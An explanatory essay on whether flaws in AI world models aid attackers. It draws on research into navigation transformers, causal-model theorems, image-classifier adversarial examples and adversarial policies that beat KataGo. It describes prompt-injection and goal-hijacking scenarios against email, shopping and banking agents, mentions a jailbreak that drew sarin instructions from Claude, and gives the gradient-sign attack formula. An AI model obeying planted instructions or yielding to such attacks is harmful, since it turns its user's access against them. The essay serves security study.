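# Do Gaps in an AI System's World Model Make It Easier or Harder to Exploit?

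## World models, their gaps and the two opposing predictions

An AI system's world model is whatever it has learned that lets it predict what is true and what its actions will lead to. A chess program that tracks which piece is on which square has a small, orderly world model. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has at best a vast and disorganized one, spread through billions of numerical weights. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, want to build the world model as a separate component instead. The idea is older than the field of AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Programmers in the 1960s wrote such models by hand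 for toy worlds of blocks and pyramids. Today's systems learn from data, and their developers cannot easily tell what one has learned by inspecting it.

A gap is a place where the world model is wrong, missing or inconsistent in a way that can affect a decision. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) gives an example from chess in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game that one of his readers sent him.

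A mistake caused by a gap in a system's world model does no harm in a friendly game, but it may do a good deal of harm when somebody else profits from it. People disagree about whether such gaps make a system safer. One view is that a system with a poor grasp of the world is safer because it cannot do much harm, whoever controls it. The opposing view is that every gap gives an outsider a way to control the system.

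### Terms

An adversary chooses part of a system's input or surroundings to make the system act against its user or developer. For example, a seller might hide a sentence in a product page for shopping assistants to read. Such an assistant is an agent, a model that uses tools to act over several steps, such as searching for flights, filling in the form and paying.

In a jailbreak, the adversary is the user, who finds an input that gets a model to do something its safety training was meant to make it refuse. Marcus cites the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave, who reported getting Claude to produce pages of instructions for making the nerve gas sarin. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in material that a model reads, and the model follows the text as an instruction. For example, an assistant may read a line at the foot of an email and forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Goal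 hijacking is a wider term for replacing a system's assigned task with one the adversary prefers, by any route. A shopping agent asked to find the cheapest printer may choose the adversary's printer because of a planted instruction, a forged discount notice or a doctored photograph.

These attacks make use of different gaps. It helps to sort the gaps by what the system gets wrong:

- What an input shows. A sticker on a road sign leads a vision system to read it as a different sign.
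- Which rules apply. A model refuses a dangerous request in plain English and answers the same request in a strange enough format.
- Who is speaking. An assistant treats a sentence in a stranger's email as if its user had typed it.
- What situation the system is in. An agent accepts a story that it is working on a test copy of a database, and deletes the real one.

One attack can exploit several gaps. For example, an attacker who poses as the user in an email and invents an emergency relies on the AI system being wrong about both who sent the message and what is happening.

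### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a system that performs very well can still have a flawed world model. They used the streets of Manhattan, a world small enough to check. They took the start and end points of New York taxi rides, computed routes on a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and wrote each route as a string of compass directions. Then they trained transformers, the type of neural network that underlies LLMs, to predict the next direction, without giving them a map. One transformer was trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths with random disturbances that imitate traffic, and one on random walks through the grid.

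All of them did very well by the usual standards. Their top-ranked next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of the pairs of places it had not seen in training.

Vafa and colleagues explain why they distrusted such scores with a variant of Connect-4, a game in which players drop disks into seven columns. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is hardly ever full. Legal next moves are therefore weak evidence of a world model. The team devised two stricter tests. The first, compression, checks whether the network allows the same onward routes after two different routes that lead to the same corner, with the same destination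 ahead. The second, distinction, checks whether, after two routes that lead to different places, the network identifies the onward routes that are possible from one and not from the other. A true map scores 1 on both tests, but the shortest-path network scored 0.10 on compression and found only 20% of the distinguishing routes.

They also drew the street map that a network's routes imply, using real streets wherever the routes allowed. The result had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To test whether the network's map was right and the errors were only slips in its written directions, the team added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate and drew the map again. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

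In a practical test, the experimenters overrode the network's choice at each turn with some small probability, substituting a random legal turn and letting the network continue from there. A valid route to the destination always remained. The share of routes that stayed valid was as follows:

| Network learned from | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% chance per turn | 75% chance per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
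| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), Keyon Vafa described the result as closing 1% of the streets, after which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. This loosely describes an experiment that forced detours with a 1% chance at each turn. The shortest-path training routes averaged somewhat under 40 directions, so only about a third of routes would meet a detour, and about a third failed. By this rough arithmetic, the networks usually failed to recover from a single detour, which makes them more brittle than Vafa's description suggests.

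According to MIT's account, detours caused all the navigation models to fail, but they barely affected the random-walk network (bottom row of the table) until they became very frequent. The 2024 paper prints this same network's impossible map. The network had a mediocre compression score of 0.50 but nearly perfect distinction scores, possibly because random walks had exposed it to turns that no efficient route would take. A world model can evidently look absurd when drawn and still be reliable where decisions depend on it, so an incoherent map alone does not show that an adversary would find a weakness to exploit.

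Vafa and colleagues also ran a hostile version of the test, which forced the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. This did about as much damage as forcing random turns. When each turn had a 1% chance of being forced, 66% of the shortest-path network's routes stayed valid, compared with 69% for random turns. The attack's weakness probably explains this more than the network's robustness does. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tried the same tactic on networks that had learned chess from game records, and it worked about as well as random play. An adversary that looked ahead for the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply did far better, and none of their 24 networks proved sound.

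### Kepler without Newton

A network might fail on detours only because detours are rare in its training data. In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts well has learned the law that generates its data. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by fitting ellipses, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to tides and cannonballs. The team trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation in the data that a prediction accounts for, and its maximum is 1).

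Next they trained the same network briefly on a new task, which was to output the gravitational force on a planet instead of its position. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see which law the network's answers amounted to, the team used symbolic regression, a procedure that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not depend on distance at all. The procedure itself was capable of finding the right answer. When the team applied it to a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it returned Newton's law all five times.

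*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the set-up. The 2025 study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and did so only approximately. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not compound, and limited the network's input to the two most recent positions. In a somewhat simplified version of the task, the network then represented the gravitational force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999, which shows that transformers can learn the law. But with a window of 100 positions, the network represented the geometry of ellipses instead, and its long-range predictions were better. Training that rewards only accurate prediction can therefore favour a model without the underlying law.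 The fix also relied on knowledge of physics. The two-position window was chosen because Newton's equations need two positions, and a developer who did not already know the law would not know to choose it.

All these networks were small and had learned only one thing. There is less evidence on LLMs, but it points the same way. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle it was given ("A sits two seats from B"). But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often gave conflicting answers about which further clues were admissible, and it scored 0.21 on compression. The orbit study included a small trial with three leading models of mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each saw a planet's path with the force given at 10 of 450 points and had to fill in the rest. They mostly did badly, but the prompt did not tell them that the numbers were forces,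 so the trial is weak evidence of whether they could have applied a law that they can all recite.

Models have improved enormously since then, but their abilities are still uneven. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of question about real scenes, but people beat every off-the-shelf model on simulated scenes. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative. *CivWorldBench* (2026) has LLMs forecast events in simulated worlds with many actors. The best model reached 29% of the attainable score, compared with 51% for an expert reference. The models also changed their forecasts as much after placebo edits to the world as after real ones. *CivWorldBench* involves no adversary, but one could plausibly exploit a system whose forecasts shift when nothing relevant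 has changed.

### Gaps as ways in

Marcus connects world models directly to safety. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable representation of particular things and their properties, such as a database or the scene inside a video game. This is a stricter requirement than the ability to predict. Ordinary software has such models by design, but he argues that LLMs are meant to work without them, and so can recite a rule and break it a moment later. He applies this argument to system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Claude's system prompt included a rule against helping with chemical weapons. Marcus reasons that to enforce the rule reliably, Claude would have to connect its words with a model of biology and a model of the current conversation. He thinks Claude has neither, and that this is why the jailbreak was able to produce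 the sarin instructions.

The argument is plausible, but Marcus offers the jailbreak as an illustration and does not test whether a better world model would have stopped it. The example is also awkward for his side, because instructions for making sarin are dangerous only if the chemistry is right. The harm in this case therefore depended on something the model had learned well.

Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, part of an earlier exchange, disputes the premise by arguing that people do not have world models in the strict sense either, only messy habits of thought that at best approximate one. If so, the lack Marcus describes is a matter of degree, and Marcus himself allows that a useful model can be incomplete and partly inaccurate. The security argument still holds, because people with messy habits of thought also fall for frauds, and an adversary needs only one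 reachable place where the approximation fails.

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from computer security. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. An AI agent runs through the same cycle, but much of what it observes comes from web pages, documents and tools that other people control. The agent must compress reality into a form it can process, and an adversary can exploit what is lost in the compression. Raghavan and Schneier write that adversaries don't need to change reality itself because "they can attack the map", meaning the agent's compressed version of it. For example, a model may register only that a web address is well formed when a person would find it suspicious. On this account, an attacker could rob a customer through a banking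 agent without breaking into the bank, by changing what the agent takes to be true about the payment.

They differ from Marcus on how much a better world model would help. They trace prompt injection to the architecture, in which trusted instructions and untrusted text reach the model in a single stream, with nothing to mark which is which. An agent could interpret everything it reads accurately and still end up serving the adversary. If they are right, a model could understand physics, chess and Manhattan very well and still be easily deceived about who is speaking.

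### Limits as protection

The other prediction is that gaps make a system harder to exploit, because nobody can get a system to do what it cannot do. A model that knows no chemistry cannot leak a chemical recipe, and an agent that loses track of its task after three steps will not complete a fraud that takes forty. A thief also usually needs to control what a system does, which is harder than making it fail. The Manhattan networks lend this some support. The shortest-path network was very easy to throw off course, but after one forced turn it mostly produced routes that led nowhere, so it would have been of little use to an adversary who wanted to bring the passenger to a particular wrong address.

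Raghavan and Schneier also make a version of this argument. They present a trilemma in which an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs. A smart and secure agent has to check everything, which is slow because, in their view, the checking cannot be left to AI. A secure and fast agent must have "intentionally limited capabilities". The trilemma is a judgement about present designs, which they argue for but do not measure or prove. Still, they hold this view while also warning that adversaries can attack the map, and they see no contradiction between the two claims.

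The two predictions need not conflict, because they are largely about different stages of an attack. Steerability is how often an adversary who reaches a system gets it to start pursuing the adversary's aim. Completion is how often a steered system achieves that aim. An attack's chance of success is the product of the two. Suppose adversaries can steer a weak agent 60% of the time, and it completes the task in 10% of those cases. Attacks then succeed 6% of the time. If its successor can be steered only 30% of the time but completes the task in 80% of those cases, attacks succeed 24% of the time, even though the successor has fewer gaps in its world model. These figures are invented, and with some other figures the success rate would fall. Only measurement can settle whether it rises or falls for real systems.

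The word "limited" also covers two different things, and the trilemma concerns only one of them. Consider a program that can only sort incoming mail into three folders. An adversary who learns to fool it completely gains only a misfiled message. Its designers chose that limit, they can state it in a sentence, and it holds whatever the message contains, so deliberate narrowness can serve as a remedy. An assistant that reads, writes and sends mail with great skill may have a different kind of limit, in that it sometimes mistakes a stranger's sentence for its owner's. Nobody chose this flaw or knows which sentences will trigger it, and when one does, the stranger can use the assistant's skill and its access to the mailbox. The Manhattan networks had this second kind of limit. Their routes looked excellent, and researchers found the fault only because they went looking for it.

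## Why a rare error matters more when an adversary chooses the situation

Suppose a taxi's map is wrong at 1% of the city's junctions, and a trip fails if it passes through any of those junctions. A trip through ten random junctions avoids every error with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so about 9.6% of trips fail. An adversary who picks the route and knows of one wrong junction can make every trip fail by routing it through that junction.

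The 9.6% is the map's average-case error, which weights the loss in each situation by how often that situation comes up. The 100% is its worst-case error, the loss in the worst situation that can come up. A benchmark score is normally an average, and most training reduces an average too, but an adversary can put all the weight on one situation.

Improvements that help ordinary users may therefore do little against an attack. If the faulty junctions all lie in back streets with a tenth of the usual traffic, only about 1% of ordinary trips fail, but the adversary can still make every trip fail. Training tends to leave errors in rarely visited places, because errors there add little to the average loss. Optimisation can also exploit such errors without an adversary, when a planner searches its own flawed model for the plan that looks best.

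### What a robust agent must have learned

How accurate does a system's world model have to be if the system is to do well whatever changes around it? Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, gave a mathematical answer. The two Google DeepMind researchers describe the world as a causal Bayesian network. This is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each variable that gives the probability of its values for each setting of its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, a number for how well things turned out. Its regret δ is the expected utility it gives up by not following the best possible policy:

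δ = E[utility under the best policy] − E[utility under the agent's policy].

An intervention is a change imposed on a variable from outside, such as curing a patient's disease. The theorem concerns local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Examples are fixing the variable, shifting it by a constant and hiding it from the agent. The theorem also allows mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random. Each is a kind of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets. Richens and Everitt count adversarial robustness among the problems that interventions can represent.

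They prove that if an agent's regret stays at or below δ under every mixture of local interventions, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the world from the agent's decisions alone. Every probability in the reconstruction, P′, is close to the true one, P:

|P′(value | direct causes) − P(value | direct causes)| ≤ γ(δ).

The error bound γ is zero when the regret δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The reconstruction covers everything that influences the utility, including variables the agent never sees, though it may omit causal links too weak to detect at that level of regret. A companion theorem establishes the converse, that a causal model with small errors is enough to find decisions with proportionally small regret.

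The result depends on several assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the variables that determine how well it turns out. This fits diagnosis or image classification, but not a robot that moves things. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but do not prove it.
- The best policy depends on what the world is like. Otherwise an agent could do well while knowing nothing.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.
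- The world contains no freak coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but never its average. Such worlds exist, but have probability zero under any smooth distribution over possible worlds.

### Reading a model off decisions

The proof involves finding the point where an agent switches from one decision to another. Richens and Everitt illustrate it with a doctor who must decide whether to give pain relief to patients whose diseases the doctor cannot observe. Here is a version with invented numbers.

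Group A consists of patients cured of disease X, and an unknown share p of them have disease Y. Group B consists of patients cured of both. The drug is worth 3 points to a patient with Y, and costs a patient without Y 1 point in side effects. A hospital fills a ward with a fraction q of patients from group A and the rest from group B. It tells the doctor q, but not which patient came from where. A share qp of the ward then has Y, so the drug's average value per patient is

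3qp − (1 − qp) = 4qp − 1.

The best policy is to prescribe when qp is above 1/4 and withhold when it is below. If the hospital raises q slowly from zero and an ideal doctor starts prescribing at q = 1/2, an observer who knows the drug's benefits and drawbacks can conclude that p = 1/2 without examining any patients. Repeating the exercise with a group in which disease X is present shows whether X makes Y more or less likely. The full proof works backwards in this way, from the variables that directly affect utility to their causes, and then to the causes of those.

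A doctor who is allowed a regret of 0.1 points per patient may switch a little early or late. A switch at q = 1/2 then shows only that 2p − 1 is between −0.1 and 0.1, so p is between 45% and 55%. Doubling the allowed regret doubles the width of that range, which is the proportionality in the theorem.

An agent's choices can reveal the causal structure of its world even when the agent is fairly careless. Richens and Everitt simulated 1,000 random worlds with two hidden yes-or-no variables and let the agent's regret reach 30% of the difference in value between its two options. They still recovered the correct causal structure about 90% of the time.

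### The theorem in reverse

The theorem's contrapositive is that if the causal model implicit in an agent's decisions is wrong by more than γ(δ), then at least one mixture of local interventions gives the agent a regret above δ.

Suppose that the doctor acts as if half of group A had disease Y, when the true share is 30%. The doctor still correctly prescribes in a ward drawn entirely from group A, because 30% is above the 25% threshold, and correctly withholds the drug in a ward drawn entirely from group B. The error changes the decision only when between half and five-sixths of the ward comes from group A. The loss is greatest just above half, where only 15% of patients have Y and prescribing loses 0.4 points per patient. If the hospital chose group A's share of the ward at random, the average loss would be about 0.07 points, but an adversary who controlled admissions could make it 0.4 every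 time.

The theorem guarantees that a damaging intervention exists, but it may be impossible to carry out, such as curing an incurable disease. The damage may also be slight. If the true share were 40%, the doctor's worst loss would be 0.2 points, and that loss shrinks towards zero as the error does. The theorem concerns the model implied by the agent's decisions, which may be more accurate than one that researchers reconstruct by another method, as with the Manhattan network trained on random walks.

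More data of the same kind may not close such a gap. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that is given a huge sample of features and labels. The sample shows how often each combination occurs, but generally not whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels. The classifier can work without that information while conditions stay the same, but not once somebody intervenes.

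The theorem assumes that the agent knows how its environment has changed, just as the doctor always knew the true mix of patients. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder, so it requires at least the same knowledge. Their companion theorem, that a good causal model is enough for low regret, does not extend to unknown changes in the same way, because a doctor with perfect knowledge of both diseases will still prescribe wrongly if somebody falsifies the admission records.

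### Longer goals require a better model

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover agents whose actions change their environment, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for them in *General agents contain world models*. It applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. In a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

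In this theorem δ is a failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best agent could. An observer can then work out the probability P of any transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof again uses a switch, this time between two bets. For example, a robot's push might open a certain door 30% of the time. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or turn right first and then have the door open more than k times. An ideal robot turns right when k is 0, 1 or 2 and left when k is 3 or more, so the observer can infer that the door opens about three times in ten.

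For a transition that happens half the time, the formula gives these maximum errors, in percentage points:

| Failure rate δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 90% | no constraint | 22 | 7.1 |

An agent that pursues long enough goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it usually fails to achieve them. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without any model of the transition probabilities. So lacking a world model need not be a defect in a program that does one narrow job in one step.

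The 2025 theorem also does not require an agent to model rare events accurately. For a transition with a probability of 0.1%, a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 101, the permitted error is about 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the probability. The agent may act as if the event never happens, with little effect on its performance in normal use. An adversary who makes the event common changes the environment, which the theorem does not cover. Richens and colleagues show, by comparison with the 2024 result, that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent may therefore handle every request its user could make and still lack the knowledge it needs when somebody tampers with its surroundings.

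Their experiments also show how much worse the worst case can be than the average. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. More experience gave better models, and with goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034. But at every level of training and every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals that a better agent could have achieved, even when their average regret was 4% or less.

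Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* shows that an agent can achieve low average regret on suitable bets only if its memory separates histories that lead to different futures, because merging two such histories makes some regret unavoidable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of the world, provided their failure rate is below one half. The proof needs that limit because choosing between two bets by coin toss already achieves at least half of the best success rate.

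Cifuentes also notes that the extended theorem assumes goals about the true state of the world. An agent whose goals concern only what it observes can be optimal without knowing the world behind the observations. For example, an assistant whose goal is to see the words "payment received" doesn't need to learn whether any money moved, so an attacker who controls the page can satisfy that goal by displaying the words.

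### From a gap to an exploit

The theorems are about what an agent must know, and leave out what an adversary can do or wants. An adversary can exploit a gap only if four conditions hold:

- Reach. The adversary can bring about a situation in which the gap affects a decision.
- Discovery. The adversary can find such a situation.
- Gain. The resulting error is worth something to the adversary.
- No stopping. The system does not recognise its uncertainty and stop, or ask for help, before the harm is done.

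An adversary can usually change much less than the theorems assume. Richens and Everitt require low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and under any mixture of those interventions. A fraudster may control the text of one web page but nothing in the bank's ledger. The contrapositive guarantees that a damaging intervention exists, but it may be outside the fraudster's control. A developer can make this more likely by restricting what outsiders can put in front of the system.

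An adversary has to find an error before exploiting it, and a better model can make that search longer. If 100 of a city's 10,000 junctions are wrong on the map, an adversary who tests junctions at random needs about 100 tries to find one. If repairs leave a single wrong junction, the search takes about 5,000 tries on average, which is 50 times as long, but a trip through that junction does as much damage as before. Where many customers use identical copies of a system, the adversary may need to search only once.

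The developer has a harder search than the adversary, because it has to find every fault that an adversary might use. Watching the system at work is not enough to find them all. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived bounds on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in unfamiliar environments, even assuming that a world model guides it. Those limits apply equally to an adversary who can only watch, but one with access to a copy of the system can create the unfamiliar situation and see what happens.

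Stopping can limit the loss from even a large gap. Suppose the doctor could give up 0.05 points per patient to refer the ward to a specialist who always decides correctly. A doctor who did so whenever the share of group A with disease Y was in doubt would never lose more than 0.05 points per patient on those wards, instead of 0.4. But the system has to recognise its own ignorance. A doctor who is sure that the share is 50% has no reason to check it, and would think prescribing and withholding were almost equally good at the mix where the loss is greatest, just above half. Stopping also offers no protection against an adversary who only wants to put the system out of service.

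### Losses for the user and control by the adversary

The theorems are least useful for assessing the condition that the attacker gains, because regret measures only the user's loss. A saboteur may want nothing more than that loss, but a thief also needs to gain something from it.

High regret shows that an adversary with enough control over the situation could make the system fail, but not that the adversary could choose which error it makes. This difference is hard to see in the doctor example because there are only two options. When the doctor should withhold the drug, the only possible error is to prescribe it, so the manufacturer profits from every such error. An agent that chooses among 1,000 actions can go wrong in 999 ways, and perhaps only one of them sends money to the thief. If its errors were random, about one in a thousand would help the thief.

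An adversary can also control an agent while causing almost no regret. Suppose an adversary plants a sentence that leads a shopping agent to buy the adversary's printer, which is as good as the best offer but costs one cent more. The adversary has decided what the agent buys, yet the user has lost only a cent, and an agent that made this mistake on every purchase would still satisfy a very strict regret bound.

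## Blind spots in systems that otherwise excel: image classifiers and Go programs

Researchers first saw clearly in image classifiers how much average-case and worst-case error can differ. A classifier takes a photograph and outputs a label, such as "cat". In 2013, when neural networks had just become good at this, researchers found that they could change a network's label for a photograph by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

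Finding one is an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a classifier f, the adversary looks for the smallest change η that alters the label:

minimise ‖η‖ subject to f(x + η) ≠ f(x).

Here ‖η‖ is the size of the change, measured, for example, as the largest change in any single pixel's brightness. The adversary can also require a particular wrong label, and so control which error the classifier makes.

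### Many tiny changes in the right direction

Solving this problem exactly is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a shortcut that fixes the size of the change in advance and makes it as harmful as possible in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, which rises as the output of the network with weights θ gets further from the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The formula uses only that direction and changes every pixel's brightness by the same small amount ε.

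A toy classifier shows why this works. Suppose it takes a grey image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, and gives every pixel a weight of +1 or −1. It adds up the weighted brightnesses and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. One photograph scores +5,000. The adversary changes every pixel by one brightness level, darkening those with weight +1 and brightening those with weight −1. Each of the 10,000 changes lowers the score by 1, so the score falls to −5,000 and the label becomes "dog". If the adversary had chosen each direction by coin toss, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by about 100.

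The shortcut also worked on real networks, which are more complicated than this sum. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives an error rate of around 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of 2 to 32 brightness levels. A change of 2 levels, which is very hard to see, caused nearly as many errors as a change of 32.

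Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear toy classifier. This explanation has held up less well than the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond along a line from an image to its adversarial version, and found that the response bends more in that direction than in a random one, whereas the linear explanation assumes that it hardly bends at all.

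Adversarial examples also transfer between networks. An adversary who cannot inspect a company's classifier can train a different network for the same task, compute an altered image that fools it, and try that image on the company's classifier. This often works, and it makes adversarial examples easier to find because the adversary can search on their own network.

### Patterns that people cannot see

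The same image can fool two networks with different weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced these shared errors to the data. They argued that photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label very well but that people cannot make sense of and an adversary can easily overwrite. Any network trained to be accurate will learn to use these patterns, because training rewards only accuracy.

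In their main experiment, the researchers trained a network on photographs whose labels look wrong to a person. They took a photograph of, for example, a dog, altered it invisibly until an existing network labelled it "cat", and filed it under "cat". They did the same with the rest of the collection, choosing the wrong labels at random. Then they trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

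The new network did well on the ordinary photographs. The visible content of its training pictures had nothing to do with their labels, so the invisible alterations must have carried information that holds for real cats. A second version gave each class one fixed wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still learned something true about ordinary photographs. Conversely, the team built a training set that kept only the features that survive an attack, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some resistance to adversarial examples.

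On this account, an adversarial example can fool a network that has made no mistake about the data. The pattern does accompany cats in photographs, and a network that relies on it correctly classifies the pictures it gets in ordinary use. Its error is about what happens when somebody adds the pattern to a picture of a dog. Richens and Everitt's classifier has the same kind of gap, since it captured how often features and labels occur together but not which causes which. People avoid the error only because they cannot see the pattern, so this is a gap relative to human perception. A developer will not find it by checking the network against ordinary photographs, however many, but an adversary can still exploit it.

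Later work disputes how much the account explains:

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small pieces of things that people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network's view of the picture is less alien than the 2019 account implies.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether networks can learn good general representations of images from non-robust features alone, as they should if these features are as useful as natural ones, and answers that they cannot.
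- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no such features, and are blind spots of one particular set of weights.

The third objection matters most for security. An attack that exploits a pattern in the training data should also work on other networks trained on similar data, but one that exploits a blind spot in a particular network's weights should be of little use against others. Both kinds of attack seem to exist, so a successful attack on one classifier suggests that other classifiers may share the fault but doesn't prove it.

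### Training on the attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data with the correct labels. Instead of the average cost on the images as they are, it minimises the average of the worst cost that an adversary could cause within the permitted change:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + η, y) ].

Every training step then includes an attack, so the method takes a lot of compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) derived formulas for how its results improve with larger networks and more data. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Ordinary accuracy on it was by then close to 100%. The best network labelled 74% of the images correctly under attack, about three points above the previous record. The formulas predicted that robustness would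 keep rising slowly with compute and level off at about 90%.

They also showed the altered images to people, whose accuracy seemed to level off near 90% as well. Some of the permitted changes had altered what the picture showed, making the original label wrong, so part of the remaining error was a fault in the test. But the network, at 74%, was still well short of the people, even though this was a toy problem and the network's developers had specified the size of the changes in advance.

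### Beating KataGo by playing badly

Failures are easier to establish in Go than in image classification, because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas one could argue that an image classifier merely classifies images differently from people. Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Since the late 2010s, programs have played better than any human.

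Adam Gleave and others had already trained opponents to beat game-playing agents, but those agents controlled simulated humanoids less well than people could, so they might have been vulnerable simply because they were weak. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. The number of positions it examines before each move, called visits, is a measure of how much computation it uses.

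The attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. During its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

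The attacking program first learned to exploit passing. A game ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules for computer Go give no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacking program claimed one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, estimated that it was about 135 points ahead and passed. The attacking program then passed too and won by about 86 points. It won 99.9% of its games this way, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The team then prevented KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the attack lost all of its next 1,000 games.

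When the team trained a new attacking program against the repaired KataGo, the program found a more serious weakness. The attacker starts a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. The attacker then captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate just one move before the capture. According to the team's Go expert, someone who had played for a few months might have found the moves to save the ring.

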